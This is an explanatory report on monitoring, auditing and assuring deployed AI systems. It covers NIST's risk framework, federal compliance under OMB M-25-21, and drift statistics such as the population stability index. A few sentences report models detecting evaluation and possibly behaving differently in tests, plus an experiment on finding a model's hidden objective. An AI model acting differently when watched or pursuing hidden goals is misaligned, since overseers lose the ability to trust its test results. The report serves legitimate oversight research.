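# Monitoring and Independently Auditing Deployed AI Systems: Methods, Frameworks and Measurable Assurance

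## What monitoring, auditing and assurance mean

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring it repeatedly while it is in use. Auditing means examining the system, or the organisation behind it, against written requirements, which auditors call criteria. Assurance is the justified confidence that this work gives to people who cannot check a claim themselves, such as customers, insurers or patients.

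Monitoring and assurance are both older than modern AI. Software engineers were building automated checks into the delivery of their products by about 2008, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which Rao, Keller and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) traces assurance as a paid service to accounting in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Applying these practices to AI is still new. After three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, Rao and colleagues judged that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology were only beginning to form. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in the country's AI assurance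 market at more than 524 and called the quality of what they sell unclear.

One example is a hospital that buys software to triage head scans. The software reads each scan as it arrives and moves any with signs of bleeding in the brain to the top of the radiologist's list. Companies already sell such tools, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to check one automatically.

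### The life of a system, and who knows what

In the design stage, the developer, the company that builds the tool, decides which scans the model will learn from and what will count as bleeding. Usually only the developer knows which hospitals, scanners and patients those scans came from, and even its records are incomplete. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) relays the concern that software development is an oral tradition, in which the reasons for decisions stay in people's heads and are lost when staff leave.

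The developer then tests the model on scans for which it knows the correct answers, chooses how readily the tool should raise an alert, and keeps the full results. The buyer normally gets a summary. Similarly, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

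At release the hospital becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Regulators may also become involved at this point. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider (roughly, the developer) of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation that includes a plan for monitoring the system once it is on the market. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists the official parties under the Act: a national authority that conducts market surveillance, a "notified body" that inspects the system and its developer for conformity, the European Commission, and possibly a court if the developer and the authority disagree.

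Once the tool is in operation, knowledge about it is divided among the hospital, the radiologist and the developer. The hospital has the patient records, later diagnoses and scanner settings. The radiologist, who is the user, sees whether a particular alert was right and knows whether colleagues have begun to ignore alerts. The developer sees little of this unless the hospital shares it. The AI Act is meant to address this. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the provider must monitor the system throughout its operational lifetime and draw on information from deployers. Rao and colleagues found obstacles to such sharing. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

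The chain is longer for general-purpose models because one company may train the model, another may build an application on it, and a third may offer that application to the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information that monitors need into data on how others have integrated and used the model, how people use each application, and what impacts and incidents occur. A single company is unlikely to hold all of this information.

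An update can begin with either the developer or the hospital. The developer knows what changed in a new version, but the hospital may see only a new version number. The hospital may also replace a scanner without the developer finding out. After the hospital retires the tool, people may still ask about past patients, and nobody can answer them unless someone kept the logs and a record of which version was running on which day.

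Auditors may need access to training data, the model itself or records of how the company governs it. The UK government says firms may withhold access because of commercial confidentiality, other priorities, ignorance of the risks their systems pose, or fear of disclosing too much when there is no agreement on what auditors need. Brundage and colleagues point out that company insiders have access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of that conflict but have too little access. Public incident databases and market regulators look across many companies, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that this can reveal failures that no provider's own monitoring would show. They rely largely on media reports and public disclosures, and do not replace checks by the organisations that run the systems.

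### Why tests before release leave the question open

Careful developers test their systems extensively before selling them. Rao and colleagues call such tests valuable but give reasons why the results may not hold once a system is in use.

Inputs change after a system is released, which is generally called drift. For the scan-reading tool, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework* names new imaging protocols, altered image processing and new or replaced devices as the usual causes of falling performance. It also lists shifts in the patient population and in how common the disease is. Ordinary software can fail in a similar way. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows machines went down. The company's first explanation, in Shaw's paraphrase, was that it had validated its last code release in February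 and had since released only data. That validation did not cover the new configuration file.

A generative system may also respond differently to identical input, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. This matters less for the hospital's purchase, since a tool that only classifies images will often give the same answer to the same scan. It matters more for triage tools built on language models, such as the two patient-facing ones that *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) examines. Shaw concludes that assurances about the results of generative AI can only be probabilistic. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in a test than in use.

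*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation method that nobody has yet validated in practice, evaluates the "configured system", which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. The triage model may detect a haemorrhage correctly but send the alert to a screen that no one watches at night. *R-BED* also separates failure from harm. If the model misses a bleed, a radiologist who reads every scan within ten minutes will catch it before it hurts the patient. Harm can also occur without a failure, because each scan that moves up the list pushes another down, and that patient waits longer even when every alert is correct.

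According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a pre-release test gives evidence about a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. That evidence supports a claim about the system in the field only as far as each of these matches real operation. A hospital assessing an AI system that reads scans, for example, can ask whether the test scans came from machines like its own, whether they included children, and whether the test covered the version it would use.

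### Monitoring, evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

People use these words loosely, often for one another. The hospital can do or obtain all five, and they give it different things.

Evaluation is the broadest activity. Brundage and colleagues use the word for anything that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations operating them. For example, the hospital might evaluate the tool before signing the contract by running it on several hundred of its own old scans and counting the bleeds it finds.

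Monitoring repeats the measurement while the system is in use. Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation", so a trial on one ward counts. The hospital is monitoring the tool if it compares the tool's alerts with the radiologists' final reports every month. Lifecycle monitoring covers repeated measurement from design to retirement.

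ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and "evaluating it objectively to determine the extent to which specified requirements" are fulfilled. Someone therefore has to define the requirements before the audit starts. An evaluation can simply report that the tool finds 93% of bleeds. An auditor asks whether 93% meets the requirement, whether the hospital does the monthly comparison that its policy promises, and whether anybody acts when a month's results are poor. Monitoring therefore supplies much of what an auditor reads. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists controls for periodic monitoring among the things an audit should examine, along with the system's fitness for purpose in its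 actual setting.

The standard terms for audits are stricter than everyday usage and depend on who does the auditing. A developer's audit of its own tool is a first-party audit, even if a consultant carries it out on the developer's behalf and under its control. If the hospital audits the developer, the audit is second-party, because a buyer has a user's interest in the product. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The labels also depend on what is being audited, so the hospital's internal audit office is a first party when it audits the hospital's own monitoring. Below, "independent audit" means an audit by a party with no stake in the result, which excludes the hospital's own inspection of its supplier, however thorough. Independent audits also vary greatly in depth. NTIA sees value in self-assessment, observing that insiders have better access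 to the material and that independent evaluations often start from their work. But insiders may judge themselves more leniently.

ISO/IEC defines certification as third-party attestation, meaning that an outside body declares, after reviewing the evidence, that fulfilment of the specified requirements has been demonstrated. The certifier keeps the declaration valid through surveillance, which means repeating the checks at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation attests that the certifier itself is competent and impartial. What a certificate establishes depends on its scope. If the developer's salesman shows the hospital a certificate for the developer's management procedures, the hospital cannot infer from it how many bleeds the tool will miss on the hospital's scanners.

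Monitoring and auditing are meant to produce assurance. NIST's glossary, using a definition from an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and notes that people typically obtain it relative to specific claims. On that reading, one can assure only a claim about the triage tool, not the tool itself. CDEI says the typical arrangement has three parties: the party responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it, and the person who relies on the result. For the triage tool, these could be the developer, an audit firm and the hospital's board. The board may trust a bad tool or distrust a good one, and CDEI counts both as failures because the purpose of assurance is trust that the evidence justifies.

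### Assurance that can be measured

Suppose the head of radiology tells the board, "We monitor for errors." That may well be true, but the board still cannot tell whether the errors are missed bleeds or false alarms, how the department counts them, how many would be too many, how certain the count is, or whether it still applies after last month's software update.

Here is another statement about the same tool, with invented figures. *From January to June 2026, version 4.2 flagged 285 of the 300 emergency head scans on which the radiologist's final report confirmed bleeding, a sensitivity of 95%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of about 92% against the minimum of 90% that the hospital had set beforehand; the claim covers adults on the present scanners and lapses at the end of 2026, or earlier if the version, the scanners or the alert setting changes.*

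The sentence is clumsy, but the board can check it and act on it. It has five parts, and "measurable assurance" here means an assurance that has all five.

| Part | What it settles | In the triage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the claim is about | The tool catches bleeding in the brain |
| Measure | How anyone would count it | Share of confirmed bleeds that the tool flagged (sensitivity) |
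| Threshold | What is good enough | At least 90%, set before the count |
| Confidence | How far chance could mislead | 95% lower bound of about 92% |
| Conditions of validity | Where, for what and until when it holds | Version, patients, scanners, alert setting, expiry date |

These five parts are the yardstick for every method, framework and certificate discussed below.

In practice, the threshold is often missing, and Rao and colleagues list the setting of baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current monitoring. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* shows the effect of this gap on emergency triage tools. Earlier evaluation had found that the tools' advice on urgency matched a reference standard in 63% of cases and agreed with clinicians' decisions for 62% of patients. A hospital cannot tell from either figure whether to buy a tool, because the field has no unified standard for them. The threshold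 also has to be set before the test, since a hospital that sets it after seeing the results can choose one the tool already meets. Srivastava therefore treats a claim about a failure rate as supported only if the evaluator fixed the maximum tolerable rate before the test and the upper confidence bound on the result does not exceed it. If the bound does exceed it, Srivastava calls the claim "unresolved", which does not mean the system is safe.

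The confidence figure covers only sampling error. A 95% lower bound comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would set the bound too high at most one time in twenty. Setting a bound on rare failures requires a large number of cases. The confidence figure does not account for errors in the count. If the radiologists overlooked some bleeds, those patients are missing from both the 285 and the 300.

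Conditions of validity specify when a past result can support a claim about the present. The hospital counted scans up to June and still relies on the result in October, which it can do only by assuming that nothing relevant has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want findings to state their assumptions explicitly and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, likewise asks that an assurance case name the versions and operating conditions it covers and the changes that require revalidation.

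Shaw, working from ordinary software engineering, arrives at something close to the yardstick. She proposes recording each property of a system as an attribute, a value, the credibility of that value and its provenance (where it came from). In her example, a system's response time must be 10 milliseconds or less 90% of the time. A benchmark gives 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high credibility, and observation gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds, with low credibility. Listing these figures side by side keeps readers from mistaking the requirement for a result.

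A claim can have all five parts and still mislead. The hospital could leave night-time scans out of its count, disclose this among the conditions, and report an excellent figure for the hours when the tool matters least. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every one of his rules and describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor. Some properties are also hard to state in this form. CDEI gives the example of fairness, where no formal guarantee about a system's outputs is possible and somebody has to judge whether a particular decision was fair in its context. An assessor's reasoned opinion on such a question can still give a hospital board grounds for confidence, but the board cannot measure this kind of assurance and has to consider how far it trusts the assessor.

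## What NIST's voluntary guidance asks for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. Organisations can adopt all, part or none of it, although some state laws build on it.

The working part of the document, which NIST calls the Core, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life. Map means describing the system, its purpose, the people it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and tracking those risks, and Manage means acting on the results. Under Govern, the hospital with the scan-triage tool would decide who is accountable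 for it. Under Map, the hospital would record that the tool reads emergency head scans and that the main danger is a missed bleed. It would count the missed bleeds under Measure, then decide under Manage whether to keep the tool, fix it or switch it off.

NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories. Each takes a sentence or two to describe an outcome the organisation should achieve, and hardly any describe a test.

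### The subcategories on monitoring, assessment and retirement

GOVERN 1.5 asks the organisation to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management, assign the roles, and decide how often the review takes place. GOVERN 1.7 asks for procedures to retire a system safely. For the triage tool, that could mean first finding out which other hospital software relies on its alerts.

Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The organisation should also consult users, outside specialists and affected communities as far as its own risk tolerance requires. Because internal experts are enough, a developer can meet MEASURE 1.3 without an independent audit, for example by bringing in a colleague from another department.

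MEASURE 2.4 asks the organisation to monitor the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components in live use. MEASURE 3.1 asks more broadly for methods, staff and documentation to identify and track risks regularly, including unanticipated ones, partly by comparing intended with actual performance. A monthly count of missed bleeds serves MEASURE 2.4. But the count may not reveal that radiologists have started to read unflagged scans less carefully because they trust the tool, so the hospital also needs the broader search in MEASURE 3.1.

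Under MANAGE 4.1, the organisation should implement a post-deployment monitoring plan. The plan should include ways to collect and evaluate user reports, appeal or override the system's outputs, respond to and recover from incidents, control changes and retire the system.

NIST added the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a companion document, on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The profile attaches suggested actions to the same subcategories. Under MANAGE 4.1, it suggests that organisations maintain monitoring procedures after release and evaluate whether they work, particularly for confabulation (false output that the system presents confidently) and for risks involving cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Under MEASURE 1.3, it suggests checking that the people who run structured feedback exercises do not also develop the model. Its suggestions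 under GOVERN 1.5 include reviews after incidents and a policy for keeping test histories. Under GOVERN 1.7, it lists factors to consider when retiring a system, including data leaks after shutdown and users' emotional attachment to the system.

The profile is more specific than the framework about what to look for, but not about what level is unacceptable. For example, it suggests that organisations establish criteria for deactivating a system, but those criteria depend on each organisation's own risk tolerance.

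### From MEASURE 2.4 to evidence

NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests ways to achieve each subcategory. NIST does not intend it as a checklist. The table applies the Playbook's main suggestions for MEASURE 2.4 to the triage tool. The evidence and choices in the second and third columns are illustrative.

| Playbook suggestion | Evidence the hospital could show | What the hospital has to choose |
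|---|---|---|
| Compare performance in use with results from before release | Monthly sensitivity next to the developer's test figure | The measure, and how large a gap matters |
| Look for unusual inputs and outputs, with alerts | A log of alerts, their causes and the response to each | The alert limits and the period they cover |
| Score outputs against correct answers as these become available | Tool alerts matched with radiologists' final reports | How many cases, and how long to wait for a diagnosis |
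| Have trained people review unexpected data and doubtful outputs | Names of reviewers, training records, the scans they reviewed | How many scans, and how often |

The Playbook names techniques, including control limits and confidence intervals, but gives no values for either. MEASURE 2.4 does not specify a metric, threshold or frequency, and GOVERN 1.5 expressly leaves the frequency of review to the organisation.

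Two hospitals could both tell a patient that they follow NIST's framework while monitoring their software differently. One could use this material to produce the kind of claim set out earlier, that the software flagged 285 of 300 bleeds, with a minimum fixed beforehand and an expiry date. The other could record how often the software is available and how quickly it processes scans, review both figures once a year, and say with some justification that it monitors functionality in production.

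An auditor would therefore need to see the monitoring policy, dated measurements and a record of what happened after a bad month. The auditor would still have to find out when the hospital chose its threshold.

### The case for leaving the numbers open

NIST's stated aim is a framework that organisations of every size and in every sector can use, and a single performance threshold would rarely suit all of them. A system that misses one bleed in ten may be intolerable in an emergency department, while a shop can tolerate a recommendation system that is wrong most of the time. A common threshold would be either too low to protect patients or so high that the shop would ignore it.

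Fixed numbers also become outdated. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Manheim and others that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Participants in NIST's workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to meet it. For example, if a regulator rewarded hospitals for sensitivity alone, a developer could satisfy the regulator by making the tool flag nearly every scan.

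Letting organisations choose their own measures mainly disadvantages people outside them. They cannot compare two systems whose owners chose different measures, and an auditor who checks against the framework can confirm that monitoring exists without learning whether the system is good enough. It also hinders toolmakers. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that inconsistent ways of generating metrics prevented their organisation from building common monitoring tools.

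In MAP 1.5, NIST asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, which is close to asking for a threshold. But the tolerance need not be a number, and the organisation need not show it to anyone. NIST could ask every organisation to write down its metric, threshold and interval before it starts counting, and to disclose them to whoever relies on the result. The organisation would still make all three choices, and an auditor would have something to check.

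The revision now under way may not add metrics or thresholds. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and these removals would supply neither. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress. By 30 September it had renamed its AI topic page, now *Super intelligence* (2017), but still listed the framework under its old name. NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. In April it had issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which it says will guide operators towards specific practices.

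In October 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published more voluntary guidance, a set of ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). The practices apply to training and evaluation, so they do not fill the gap for systems already in use.

### What practitioners told NIST in 2025

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, shows that organisations struggle to make the choices the framework leaves to them. Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and reached 87 by following citations and participants' suggestions. They also held three workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of more than 250. Nobody recorded the sessions. Two reviewers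 sorted statements from notes, chat logs and shared documents into themes.

The result is a list of difficulties that informed people mentioned. It cannot show how common each difficulty is or what share of organisations monitor their systems well, and it includes no tests of monitoring methods.

The report sorts monitoring into six categories. For the triage tool, functionality monitoring would check whether it still finds bleeds. Operational monitoring would check whether scans and alerts get through without interruption, and human-factors monitoring would look at how radiologists work with the tool. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws, standards and internal rules. Monitoring of large-scale impacts covers wide downstream effects, such as a change in how hospitals across a region treat patients. Rao and colleagues say that the categories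 overlap.

Operational and compliance monitoring received the least attention in both the papers and the workshops. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the discussions, while human factors took up a larger share of the discussions. NIST suggests that research may be neglecting human factors. Workshop participants had many questions about them, including who is using a system and how people change their behaviour as they get used to it. One participant said automated surveys are of limited help because most users ignore them and the unhappy ones answer.

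Some difficulties applied to every kind of monitoring. Participants complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", so auditors have no agreed criteria for judging the monitoring itself. Some did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Others said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. One said that measuring and recording uncertainty was extremely important and "in fact, ignored". If that is typical, many monitoring records lack the uncertainty estimates that measurable claims need.

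Lack of visibility was another common complaint. Developers depend on deployers for information, as in the hospital's case, and employers may not know which AI services their staff use through personal accounts. Rao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The model had not yet been deployed, but an outside auditor of a system in use could face the same obstacle.

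The pace of change makes this worse. Vendors add features to products after a deployer has approved them, and the deployer has to work out whether its monitoring covers the new features. Human reviewers may not keep up with a system that gains users quickly. Automated review is faster, but participants had not settled on how to combine it with human judgment.

Several participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, and some singled out agents that work on long tasks. One said vendors have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and participants asked why anyone should trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so frequent. Field studies can wait months for approval inside an organisation. One participant expected "blind spots and overconfidence" where qualified staff are missing.

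The difficulties specific to functionality monitoring matter most for MEASURE 2.4. Participants lacked ground truth (the correct answers against which to score outputs) as well as baselines and thresholds. The hospital eventually gets these answers because a radiologist reports on every scan. For many other systems, the correct answer arrives late, costs too much to obtain or never arrives.

Rao and colleagues list many unsettled questions from participants, including which existing metrics are adequate, how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation, and who is responsible for acting on a problem. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

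So practitioners are unsure how to choose the metric, threshold and frequency that NIST leaves to them. This weakens the argument for flexibility, because a hospital with no validated method gains little from being free to choose one. It also weakens the argument for fixing numbers nationally, because NIST would have little evidence to base them on. The more modest demand, that organisations state their choices in advance, does not require anyone to know the right answer.

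By November 2026 NIST had made a little more progress on incident management. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

### A binding duty for federal agencies

US federal agencies have had less freedom than private companies. On 3 April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI used for patient diagnosis is high-impact, so a federal hospital would normally have to treat the triage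 tool that way.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. They must also keep monitoring it, "where feasible" through testing and periodic human review that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or the context of use. Vought sets no metric, threshold or interval for this monitoring. In the impact assessment, agencies may support the expected benefits with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and each agency sets its own schedule for reassessment.

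A reviewer who had no part in developing the system must examine the impact assessment. But the reviewer works in the same agency, so this is not an independent audit in the sense used here. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices, and the memorandum requires them to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a requirement after a written assessment finds that meeting it would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

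### What agencies had done by the deadline

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The results ranged from self-reported full compliance to no reply.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the largest set of systems in the article. It had filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or discontinued any that did not meet the requirements.

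A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory recorded that the monitoring protocols for that use were still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the one deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassification ends the monitoring duty, so the classification deserves as much scrutiny as the monitoring.

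Such decisions are fairly common. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an outside reconstruction of the government's consolidated inventory for 2025, counts 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. The 110 are about a fifth of the combined total. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security appeared to make such decisions often.

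Homeland Security was also among five departments that had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory by early April. The others were Justice, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Commerce, which includes NIST. The missing inventories don't prove that the departments failed to monitor their systems, and Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It posted its inventory in July, but FedScoop found that the inventory raised new questions. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* had already reported in February that the FBI, which is part of Justice, seemed to be deploying high-impact AI faster than it was documenting safeguards.

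Waivers were rare in April. The one FedScoop described, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, removed the independent review for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Waivers may become more common. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported in October that a new directive lets Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including those on prohibited uses.

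The scope of the duty is also open to interpretation. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to determine the terms of federal employment, including pre-employment screening, is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person actually makes the decision and the tool's output is a minor part of it. Someone would have to check whether that is true in a particular hiring office.

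Staff shortages may limit what agencies can do even where they accept the duty. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that keeping a human in the AI loop is "untenable" due to cuts (Will, 2026). Since M-25-21 requires periodic human review only where feasible, an agency could argue that it no longer has the staff to do it.

### Adoption and effect

The inventories show that an agency has, or sometimes has not, written a monitoring protocol, named a reviewer or completed an assessment, but they don't show how often a system was wrong before and after the agency took these steps. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute said of the Justice Department's inventory that it was extremely difficult to tell how good the systems were or who was auditing or testing them.

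Evidence about private organisations that use NIST's framework can have the same weakness. NIST points readers to examples of organisations that build on the framework. These can help a newcomer see how to apply it, but a company's description of its own practice does not show whether the practice prevented errors. In the 2023 framework, NIST left to future work the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including any improvement in the trustworthiness of AI systems.

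The federal record also lacks evidence of effect. Agencies could have collected some around the April 2026 deadline, which brought hundreds of systems under the same duties at about the same time. An agency that had recorded error rates and successful appeals for a year before the deadline could have compared them with the following year's figures and with those of similar systems outside the rules. The compliance fields that agencies publish do not provide this comparison.

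Counting incidents would not be enough to show whether care had improved. A hospital that starts looking for missed bleeds will find more of them, so its recorded failures may rise even as its care improves. It would need a measure that does not depend on its own monitoring. For example, it could have outside radiologists reread a random sample of scans from before and after the change, without telling them which were which.

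## Checking whether a predictive model still works

A credit scorecard, a hiring filter and a clinical risk model all take facts about a person and return a score or a class. Checking them in use is part of what NIST calls functionality monitoring. Banks, for example, routinely check their credit scorecards, which estimate the chance that a customer will default. Default usually means missing three payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023).

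### What can change

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) traces a drop in a model's performance to changes in the inputs, in how often the outcome occurs (the base rate), or in the relation between the inputs and the outcome.

Inputs change when the lender starts advertising to students and its applicants become younger. The scorecard may still be accurate for them, or it may do badly on people who were rare in its original data. Feng and colleagues cite a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. It became less accurate when COVID-19 changed patients' breathing rates and how they arrived at hospital.

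A drop in the base rate can make alerts less reliable even if the model is as good as before. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have the disease, half of its alerts are right, but if only 2% have it, about 16% are right.

The relation between inputs and outcomes changes when people with the same income and debts start to default more often, perhaps because interest rates have risen. The same score then means a higher risk.

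Sometimes only the measurement has changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider checks the whole population's credit files for marketing, which adds one enquiry to each file. A scorecard that treats more than two recent enquiries as a warning sign will then lower some people's scores, although they are as likely to repay as before.

### From reference data to a decision

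To monitor the scorecard, the lender chooses reference data, usually the sample on which it built the model. It then collects live data in the same form over a fixed period, calculates a statistic that measures how much the two differ, and compares it with an alarm threshold. If the statistic crosses the threshold, somebody has to find out why. The cause may be a broken data feed, a new kind of customer or a real change in risk, and each needs a different response.

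Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, went through these steps with a model that ranks chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The laboratory had switched to a new test kit after March. The investigators reran the model on past data, with and without a correction for the kit. They concluded that the shift could have affected the final risk score if the model had relied more on that test, so the model apparently did not need repair.

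When a model needs repair, the simplest option is recalibration, which maps the model's scores to new probabilities without changing the model itself. Feng and colleagues say that simple updates often work well in medicine, where new data accumulate slowly, while a fully retrained model can fit noise. Retraining on recent data alone can also erase what the model learned earlier. An update that improves results on average can still worsen them for some group of patients, so the new version needs testing before anyone relies on it.

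Withdrawing a model also has risks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI "judges" that check the output of other clinical systems. It warns that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, and recommends verifying the fallback before release.

### The population stability index

The statistic that lenders use most is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts customers into bins, for example by score, and compares the share in each bin when it built the model (the expected share) with the share now (the actual share):

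PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here Σ is the sum over all bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a shift in one bin cannot cancel a shift in another.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
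| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | +0.15 | +0.560 | 0.0839 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **about 0.14** |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. The lender's PSI of 0.14 therefore counts as a small change, although the share of high-risk customers has risen by three quarters.

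These cut-offs have a weak basis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes. Both error rates depend on the number of customers and bins. In large samples, a rescaled PSI follows a chi-square distribution if the population has not changed, so the size of chance variation can be calculated. Suppose there are ten bins of equal size and the expected shares are exact. With 100 new customers, the index for an unchanged population will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000, it will rarely exceed 0.002, so a value of 0.05 almost certainly reflects a real change, even though it is below the 0.1 cut-off. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) also argues that fixed cut-offs call for rebuilding a model too often in small samples and not often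 enough in large ones. Another problem is that the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two samples.

Replacing the cut-offs with an ordinary significance test creates a different problem, because in large samples the test can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its scorecard and are 50.5% male now, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test rejects stability at any usual significance level, but few bankers would care about a difference of half a percentage point.

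They propose two measures that do not depend on sample size in this way. One is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 85% for the lender in the table. The other is a weighted average of the shifts in each bin, scaled by how much that bin would normally vary. They suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant, a cut-off based on simulated examples. The lender's shift is about 0.23, more than twice that cut-off, even though it counts as "small" under the customary rule.

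The lender can't tell from either rule whether it will lose money. It would do better to decide how many extra defaults it can tolerate and then calculate how large a shift would produce them.

### Control charts, false alarms and delay

A PSI compares two batches of data. Control charts, which come from factory quality control, follow a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range.

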